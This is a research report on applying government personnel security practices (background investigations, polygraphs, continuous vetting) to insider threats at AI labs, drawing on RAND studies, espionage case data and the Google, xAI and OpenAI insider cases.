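# Whether Government Personnel Security and Insider Threat Programs Can Protect AI Models

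## What insiders can take from an AI lab

Personnel security is the set of measures an organization uses to decide whom to trust with access to secrets or dangerous materials, and whether to keep trusting them. Governments have developed it furthest. In the United States, anyone who handles classified information needs a clearance, which is a government decision that the person is eligible for access. Officials investigate the person's past before deciding, and automated checks of outside records continue while the clearance lasts. Agencies also run insider threat programs, which combine computer monitoring, personnel records and reports from colleagues. A separate system certifies people who work with nuclear weapons. All of these measures address insiders, meaning people with authorized access who harm the organization on purpose, under pressure or through carelessness.

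Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, face the same problem as private employers. An engineer stole valuable documents from Google, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says one of its engineers did the same there. How much the government's methods could help these companies depends first on what there is to take and who might take it.

### Weights and insights

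A trained AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. A thief would avoid the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, the thief would need only processing power and the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights. The developer could no longer restrict or monitor how the copy was used, and no one could recall it. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked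 permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab can spot or block unauthorized copying more easily than it could for a document. Few people need access to the full weights, because most work with a model goes through an interface that returns its answers without exposing the weights. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a small number of guarded systems.

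Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to these insights and found that they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so there is no single object to guard. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to reveal some of them.

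This difference determines how much a lab has to rely on trust. Engineering can replace much of the trust needed to protect weights, since even a dishonest employee cannot steal a file they cannot read. But a researcher has to know a training method to use it, and will still know it after resigning. The lab can limit how much each person learns, a practice security officers call compartmentation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights. Beyond that, the lab has to choose its people well and notice when something about them changes.

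### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their resources. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can. RAND then defined a security level for each category as the protection needed to withstand its attackers. Security Level 1 is the protection that any technology company has. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

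RAND put the disgruntled employee in the third category of attacker, alongside hackers and terrorists, so a lab at SL3 should be able to withstand a staff member who acts alone. A state can also use people inside the lab. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes a human intelligence group, which covers bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressure on the organization as a whole, and access that the organization itself approves. The 32 experts differed widely on how feasible such operations are. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, although only two of them specialized in insider threats.

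Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a parallel scale of five levels of protection for insights. The third level introduces formal classification, compartmentation and insider-risk controls. The top two could require intensive vetting, isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would make an AI researcher's working conditions closer to those of a classified weapons program than those of a software company. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

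### Kinds of insider

People who take things from a lab have different reasons, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

A planted applicant seeks the job in order to steal. Checks before hiring offer the best chance of stopping such a person, though the applicant will have prepared for them. A recruited or coerced employee joins in good faith and turns later, for money, out of loyalty or under threat, so there may be nothing for a hiring check to find. In one example from the technology industry, prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo of using their jobs at Twitter to pass private information about users to Saudi officials (Justice Department, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022.

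Some insiders steal without a sponsor, to start a company or to take material to their next employer. A leaker acting on conscience wants the public or a regulator to know what the lab is doing. That person may have no debts, no foreign contacts and an excellent work record, which gives an investigator few warning signs. Some of what a company would call leaking may also be lawful whistleblowing. A careless worker means no harm but lends a colleague a badge or pastes a design into the wrong channel.

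Real cases mix these types. Linwei Ding stole on his own initiative, but he had help from a colleague who may have thought it was a small favor. He is the only person in the three AI company cases below whom a court has found guilty.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers, a job that gave him legitimate access to the designs he later copied. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied data from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 500 files this way between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but copying the data into Notes first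 helped him avoid immediate detection.

Ding was meanwhile involved with two Chinese companies without telling Google. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. From late October he spent five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan.

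Google caught part of this in December 2023, when it detected new uploads to a second personal account. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the 500 earlier files. According to the passages of the indictment in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States on December 4, 6 and 8 while Ding was in China, and later told Google that Ding had requested it.

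Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned. Around December 29 Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff only then locked his laptop, reviewed his network history, found the older uploads and watched the footage of the badge scans. The FBI executed its first search warrant on January 6, the day before the flight, and arrested him in March 2024.

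Prosecutors also listed Google's safeguards: guards, cameras, two-factor logins, restricted network access for staff traveling in China, and analysts who looked for mismatches between where an employee logged in and where the employee's badge opened a door. They had reason to make the list long, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Even so, the list describes a company that took security seriously, and the first uploads still went unnoticed for nineteen months, until news of a conference exposed them.

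In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages on Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These were designs for the hardware and software used to train models, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any weights. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

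On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the guilty verdicts on the seven espionage counts, finding no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government." The theft convictions stood, although the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

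On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reported $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

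A jury found that Ding stole the files, and the trial judge agreed, but the prosecution failed to prove that he acted for a state. If someone this disorganized could copy confidential files for almost a year, a careful thief with professional help would presumably do better.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken trade secrets about its chatbot Grok to bring to OpenAI. Most of what is public about Li comes from xAI. According to the company's account in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of company stock and quit three days later. xAI says that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen the material and tried to conceal the theft.

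A month later xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case with prejudice in June 2026, so xAI cannot file it again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any disclosure, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told Konduparty (2026) that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets. The ruling did not decide whether Li took the files.

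Lin's reasoning matters especially for insights. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked such questions. A lab that loses a researcher to a rival therefore has a weak claim against the rival unless it can prove that the rival sought its secrets or knowingly received them.

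### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company estimated that someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications.

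The prosecutors' case, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), rests largely on camera footage and the contents of a bag. The footage allegedly shows Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. On October 5, it allegedly shows him going in and appearing to look behind the television. That day, prosecutors say, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

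The motive is less clear. Reuters reported regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). It also cited a court filing in which prosecutors allege that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. None of this establishes who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings.

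Alfozan has not stood trial, and his defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in late November. By December 3, prosecutors were asking the court to revoke his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

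Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders and board since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their main complaint was that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. One source said that an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anyone found the recorder.

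These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and a better-organized code repository would not have stopped someone from putting a microphone in a conference room. But the complaint and the criminal case overlap in one respect. If the prosecutors are right, an engineer with no role in executive meetings could look up rooms, calendars and travel plans just by querying a company tool.

### Records, powers, penalties and effort

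Google had much of the evidence against Ding in its own logs long before anyone looked at them. The FBI needed a warrant to search his personal accounts, and no company can obtain one itself. The state also imposed his punishment, which was light.

Government programs rely, in different proportions, on records about a person's life outside work, legal powers to search and to question, penalties that people fear, and steady effort by managers. A company has its own logs, badge data and cameras, but knows much less about an employee's debts, arrests or foreign contacts. It can dismiss people, sue them and call the police. It can also supply all the management effort needed, if it accepts the expense and the slower work. Whether vetting, monitoring, two-person rules or nuclear reliability programs would work at a company depends on which of these resources makes each one effective, and whether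 the company has it.

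## Background investigations, clearance decisions and the polygraph

The US government does much of its vetting before it grants access to classified information. It weighs the findings of a background investigation against written guidelines, and some agencies also use a polygraph test. An AI lab that did the same would aim to keep dangerous people out from the start. Decades of espionage cases give some idea of how well this screening works, but they don't include the people the government turned away.

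Clearances come in three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage a disclosure could do. Agencies divide some of the most sensitive intelligence into compartments. People with a clearance may see particular classified information only if they need it for their job.

### From sponsorship to appeal

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the steps for getting a security clearance. People can't apply on their own, because a federal agency or a contractor that does classified work has to sponsor them for a job that needs the clearance, usually with an offer that depends on passing.

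Applicants then fill in a questionnaire, and many also give fingerprints. For decades the questionnaire has been Standard Form 86 (SF-86), on which applicants report their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health care. A simpler form is slowly replacing the SF-86 and two related forms. Officials collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report on vetting reform, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

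The sponsor quickly checks the applicant's identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. If these checks find no problems, the sponsor may grant an interim clearance or let the applicant start work while the full investigation continues. About 80% of people in federal vetting of all kinds start work before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data.

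Some interim clearances are granted by mistake. Jones's 2026 article *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, written for a job board that serves cleared workers, cites an official letter about 486 contractor employees who were denied clearances by the Defense Department in 2017. The department had already given 165 of them interim clearances. Of those, 151 had concealed problems that the quick checks missed and the full investigation found. The letter shows a weakness in interim clearances, but it is also some of the best public evidence that full investigations uncover what people hide.

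The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95% of background investigations. An investigator verifies the questionnaire, collects records and searches databases. For higher levels of trust, the investigator also interviews the applicant, references and other people who know the applicant. A separate trained official, the adjudicator, reads the finished file and makes the decision.

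Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that can ease it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if a medical emergency caused them and the applicant is paying them off. Unexplained wealth is also a concern.

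No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. Under the "whole-person concept," the adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether anyone could use it for blackmail and whether it is likely to happen again. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. One agency may turn down a person whom another would clear, because agencies differ in the risks they accept and some add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination.

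An agency that intends to deny a clearance sends the applicant a letter explaining why. The applicant can answer in writing, a right that DCSA (2024) confirmed when the Defense Department revised its appeals process that December. Contractor employees can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the department publishes the judge's decision. ClearanceJobs, a news site about clearances, found that appeals over drug use usually involved people who had failed to disclose it or who planned to continue because their state allowed it. The automated checks then begin for applicants who succeed.

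### Few refusals and long waits

It is hard to find out how many applicants fail. The *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), was the last edition to give denial rates for named agencies. That year the CIA denied 8.5% of initial cases and the National Security Agency 6.1%, while the FBI denied 0.1% and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) none. Much of the gap comes from procedure, because the FBI and the State Department can drop an applicant at an earlier suitability review and do not count that as a clearance denial.

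There is no comparable current figure. Jones found that ODNI redacted the denial rates in its report for fiscal 2019 and has released no later edition. But the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, still requires a report on the percentage of investigations that end in denial or revocation. The Defense Department's adjudicators recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, or 0.22%. Those cases include both new applicants and people who already held clearances, and some of the decisions had nothing to do with classified information.

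The department's older numbers are higher. It denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year between fiscal 2016 and 2019, according to records that ClearanceJobs (2021) described. Its adjudicators took about 337,000 actions a year between 2012 and 2018, based on Jones's total, so the rate of denials and revocations was probably below 2%.

Financial problems are the usual reason for denying a clearance. Of the 486 contractor denials in 2017, 378 cited finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drugs and 33 foreign influence, with some cases citing more than one. Mental health matters far less than applicants tend to fear. In 2.36 million actions over seven years, the department's adjudicators denied or revoked 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone.

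Contractor employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to figures that DCSA gave to industry in 2026 and ClearanceJobs reported. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days. Across government, DCSA's investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret jobs, averaged 82 days between April and June 2026. That was down from 108 days in the previous quarter but well above the 45-day goal. Most people avoid the full wait through preliminary decisions, which took about 24 days for such positions.

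Earlier official figures usually covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so comparing them with these figures would exaggerate any slowdown. The earlier figures were also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more.

### The USIS investigations

Adjudicators depend on investigation files, which have not always been properly reviewed. In 1996 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background investigations, turned its investigative staff into a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS). In a civil fraud case, the Justice Department alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS submitted at least 665,000 investigations to OPM as complete, although its staff had skipped quality reviews that the contract required.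 These made up about 40% of the company's investigations in that period. The department said that managers called the practice "dumping" or "flushing" and used it to meet revenue targets.

USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments it said OPM owed. No court found it liable. OPM had ended its contracts with USIS in 2014, and ODNI listed the loss of a major investigation contractor among the reasons for delays in 2015.

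The case does not show how many unsuitable people received clearances, since a file can be sound even if nobody reviewed it. But an AI lab that paid an outside firm for each finished background check would create the same incentive to work quickly, and would learn little about the quality of the checks unless its own staff reviewed a sample of the files.

### Spies who already had clearances

The fullest public data on American spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon founded in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) uses open sources to compile the histories of 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offenses. They include leakers and people who broke export laws, as well as some who fled, died or made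 a deal before a court could convict them of spying.

Herbig's tables show that 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. At least 12 of the 62 had held a clearance earlier and used secrets they remembered or had kept. Therefore, about three-quarters of those whose status is known had passed a government investigation at some point.

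Not all of them were loyal when they passed. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He obtained Secret and then Top Secret clearances at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student, planned to start spying as soon as his clearance came through, and Air Force investigators caught him in a sting. The tables record whether people held a clearance when their spying began, but not how many decided to spy only after getting one.

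Herbig has information on how 207 of the 209 people became involved. Of these, 120 volunteered, either for money or to support a cause. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. Teaching employees to recognize a foreign recruiter would therefore have made no difference in most of these cases.

Herbig also identified each person's only or strongest motive, but cautioned that this takes judgment and that spies tend to give flattering accounts of themselves afterward.

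| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Money is the most common motive for spying, which gives adjudicators some reason to worry about finances, but since 1990 loyalty to another country or cause has become almost as common. Several SEAD 4 guidelines treat vulnerability to blackmail or pressure as a danger, but coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. The data are consistent with blackmail never having been a common way to recruit Americans, but also with the government having been good at keeping out people whom a foreign service could blackmail.

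Aldrich Ames was one of the most damaging spies to get past the personnel security system. He had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he needed money, so an investigation at hiring could not have found his plan to spy. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash on a government salary, before the FBI arrested him in 1994. He is one of four people in Herbig's data who made a million dollars or more from spying.

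Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and was selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence by 1979. He spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph during those years, so it is unknown whether he would have passed. His case shows that an agency can exempt its trusted staff from a test that other agencies rely on.

Ana Montes was a Cuban agent before she joined the DIA, where she became its leading analyst on Cuba. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student, recruited her in 1984, and in March 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes started at the DIA later that year and passed a polygraph there in 1994. She worked for Cuba for about 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001. Montes was the equivalent of a planted applicant at an AI lab. Checks before hiring have a better chance of stopping this kind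 of insider than any other, but they failed to stop her.

### What the failures leave out

Herbig's 209 cases are mostly people whom the government trusted and later caught. They cannot include someone who looked at the SF-86 and decided not to apply, someone who would have spied had an adjudicator not denied them a clearance over unpaid debts, or spies whom nobody has found.

Glenn Shriver's case is one of the few screening successes that left a record. Chinese intelligence officers paid him to seek work with the US government. He applied to the CIA, lied on the questionnaire and in screening interviews, and never got the job. Herbig's list includes him among the offenders without a clearance and records a four-year prison sentence.

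The known failures are also few for the number of people involved. In Herbig's data, 37 people with clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, or fewer than two a year. In October 2015, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, according to ODNI. Vetting may be the reason, but hardly anyone might spy even without it, or many spies may remain undetected. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar groups with and without vetting, and no government will give unvetted people access to its secrets for such a study.

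The many spies who held security clearances give an AI lab reason not to treat a clean background check as proof of loyalty, especially years later, but they don't justify skipping the checks.

### Polygraph accuracy and the base rate

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Fear of being caught can produce these responses, but so can ordinary nerves. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that specific act, but employee screening starts with no known act, so the questions have to be general, such as whether the person has ever given classified information to someone unauthorized. Even an honest employee may be unsure how to answer that.

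The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the standard review of the evidence. Its committee assessed 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It concluded that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested haven't been trained to beat them. The committee thought that accuracy would be lower outside the laboratory, and lower still in screening. The only field study it found that directly measured accuracy in screening job applicants was flawed.

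The larger difficulty is that spies are rare. When few people in a population have the trait being tested for (a low base rate), even a good test flags mostly innocent people. The National Research Council committee illustrated this with 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. An index of 0.90 was a generous assumption, because the committee's plot of 52 sets of laboratory results had reference curves at 0.81 and 0.91, and the committee expected lower accuracy in real screening.

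The examiner must also choose how suspicious a chart has to look before the person fails. At a sensitive setting, 8 of the 10 spies fail, along with 1,598 (about 16%) of the loyal employees. Someone who fails therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy (8 out of 1,606). At a strict setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but only 2 spies fail, and the other 8 keep their access. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

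An AI lab with 2,000 employees and 2 spies has the same base rate, one in a thousand. Federal law bars most private employers from polygraphing their staff, but a lab that could do so would get results in the same proportions.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies: spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
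| Lab of 2,000, 2 spies: spies expected to fail | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Loyal employees expected to fail | 320 | 8 |
| Chance that both spies pass | 4% | 64% |

The last row assumes that one spy's result does not affect the other's. At the sensitive setting, the lab would probably flag one or both spies, but would have to pick them out from about 320 innocent colleagues, nearly a sixth of its staff. At the strict setting, it would most likely miss both. Two spies among 2,000 people is a pessimistic guess. If there were none, the sensitive test would still flag about 320 people, and the lab would have no way of knowing that none of them was a spy.

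Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually solve it by giving a second, more accurate test to people who test positive on the first. The committee pointed out that no such follow-up test exists for people who fail a polygraph. It advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee.

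The same arithmetic applies to any sign that is common among innocent people, including debt and foreign relatives. Narrowing the group of suspects helps a good deal. Suppose a file has leaked and only 20 people could have taken it, one of whom did. With the same error rates, about three innocent people would fail the polygraph, and anyone who failed would have roughly a one in five chance of being the thief. Failing would still be far from proof, but an investigator could manage a list that short. A lab with precise access logs could identify the 20 people without a polygraph.

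The table also assumes that spies do not prepare for the test. The committee warned that people can use physical or mental effort to alter every response a polygraph measures, and that the most serious adversaries have the strongest motive to learn how. Montes had practiced in Cuba. Ames later said that his Soviet handlers had simply advised him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner.

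### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph reply that detecting lies is only part of its purpose. The prospect of a test may deter spies from applying and employees from breaking the rules, and examinees sometimes admit things that no investigator would otherwise have found. The National Research Council judged from field reports and indirect scientific evidence that polygraph testing probably has some value for deterrence and for drawing admissions.

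Some of the support for the polygraph comes from psychology experiments in which volunteers who believed a machine could detect their lies tended to admit more about themselves, even when the machine was fake. This suggests that an inaccurate polygraph could still draw out the truth, but the volunteers had far less to lose than a spy does. An admission may also concern something minor, such as an old rule violation, and agencies can count it as a success even if it has nothing to do with espionage.

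The polygraph has clearly helped catch at least one spy. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. In October 1995 he did not pass a routine polygraph, which led investigators to put him under surveillance and look into his travel and finances. They arrested him in November 1996. The CIA treated the result as a reason to look more closely, which is how the committee later recommended using such results.

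Cases like his seem to be uncommon. Herbig recorded 258 mentions of how offenders were discovered, and surveillance and tips account for 154 of them. Another 43 fall into a mixed category that includes suspicious polygraph results, video monitoring, police searches, financial analysis and several other methods. Agencies often keep their methods secret, so the number of polygraph detections could be higher than recorded, but nothing in the public record suggests that polygraphs catch many spies.

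If the polygraph deters people because they believe it works, an agency has a motive to encourage that belief, and its own managers may come to share it. The committee warned that overconfidence could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. When Ames passed his second test in 1991, the CIA had been losing Soviet sources for six years and was still looking for the cause.

The polygraph would probably be a weaker deterrent at an AI lab than at an intelligence agency. Deterrence depends on employees believing that the test works, and many lab employees evaluate classifiers as part of their jobs, so they could calculate the 320 false alarms themselves. Some would worry about being among them. The committee listed the loss of highly skilled people, through false suspicion or the fear of it, among the drawbacks of polygraph screening.

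## Continuous vetting after the clearance is granted

Officials who grant a clearance cannot predict what someone like Aldrich Ames will do years later. For decades the US government reinvestigated cleared people at fixed intervals, every five years for a Top Secret clearance, ten for Secret and fifteen for Confidential. In between, it relied mostly on them to report their own problems. It has now replaced nearly all of these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers check outside records on people for as long as they hold a clearance. A mass shooting in 2013 was a major reason for the change.

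### Aaron Alexis and the Washington Navy Yard

Aaron Alexis, a computer technician for a Navy subcontractor, held a Secret clearance. On September 16, 2013, he used a valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard with a concealed shotgun. He killed 12 people and wounded four before police shot him dead.

The Navy granted Alexis his clearance in March 2008, after he enlisted. He received the cheapest kind of background investigation, which cost $210 by 2014 and did not verify an applicant's jobs, education or references. The investigation found a 2004 arrest in Seattle that he had not disclosed. Alexis told the investigator that he had deflated the tires of someone's car after an argument, but he had shot them out with a .45 caliber pistol, according to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013). The details were in a Seattle police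 report that the investigators never obtained.

A senior official told senators that USIS, the contractor that handled the case, did not try to get the report, according to ABC News' *US Official Makes 'Shocking' Admission About Navy Yard Shooting* (2013). An attempt might have failed anyway, because Seattle was among 450 police departments that, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014), did not fully cooperate with federal background investigators.

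Alexis's file also showed that he had claimed to live in Washington State during two years when he claimed to work in New York. Adjudicators had about 20 minutes for each case. The Defense Department's reviewers later spent two hours on his file and found numerous inconsistencies that everyone had missed. The Navy attached conditions to his clearance, including that he deal with his debts, but nobody checked whether he met them.

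Police arrested Alexis again in Georgia in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in Texas in September 2010 for firing a gun. His squadron reported neither arrest to the clearance office, partly because his daily work did not involve secrets. "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt," a Navy official told the reviewers. His next investigation was not due until 2017. When the subcontractor, The Experts, hired him in 2012, his clearance was still valid and his security record was clean.

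The clearest warnings came in August 2013, while Alexis was working at a naval base in Newport, Rhode Island. According to the U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013), he told colleagues and police that three people were following him between hotels, talking to him through the walls and using a machine to keep him awake. Newport police faxed their report to the base's security office, noting that they were passing it on "in the event this person escalates." The base's police considered only whether state law allowed them to detain him. They didn't report his behavior as a clearance matter because they hadn't been trained to do so.

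The Experts withdrew his access to classified information on August 7. Two days later, its human resources director called his mother, who said he had been paranoid before. The managers nevertheless decided that the information was rumor and that reporting it might violate his privacy, and they restored his access the same day. Three employees of the main contractor, HP Enterprise Services, also knew about his behavior, but none told their company's security office.

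The official reviews differed on how much this mattered. The Navy concluded that a report from either contractor, if properly acted on, would have ended Alexis's access and interrupted the events that led to the shooting. The Defense Department's internal reviewers also listed missed opportunities, but cautioned that the clearance process was not designed to prevent this kind of violence. By March 2014 the Pentagon was publicly saying that the shooting could have been prevented, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported. The Navy's conclusion assumes that officials would have acted within five weeks. That is plausible for a base commander, who can bar someone from entering, but less so for a clearance office that received 45,000 incident reports a year.

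Automated checks would probably have found Alexis's 2010 gun arrest within weeks. They would have found little from August 2013, when nobody arrested him and the evidence was mostly what colleagues, a hotel clerk and police officers had seen and heard.

### The Army pilot and Trusted Workforce 2.0

The Pentagon already had a prototype for automated checks that could search more than 40 government and commercial databases. In a pilot described in the internal review, it screened 3,370 Army soldiers, civilians and contractors and found unreported derogatory information on 731 (22%). Most of it was not serious enough to need a new investigation. The Army reinvestigated 176 people and found serious problems with 99, including drug abuse, domestic abuse and financial trouble. It revoked 55 clearances and suspended the access of the other 44 people.

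These results suggest that self-reporting misses many problems, although some had probably built up over years. The reviewers recommended continuous checks for everyone with a clearance. They also expected the checks to make people more honest, since someone who thinks the government will find out about an arrest has a reason to report it first.

The reform that eventually put this into practice is called Trusted Workforce 2.0. It began in 2018 by reducing a backlog of investigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Continuous vetting now draws on several kinds of records:

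- criminal records, including arrests
- credit reports, bankruptcies and reports of suspicious financial transactions
- foreign travel
- terrorism watchlists
- public records, such as court judgments

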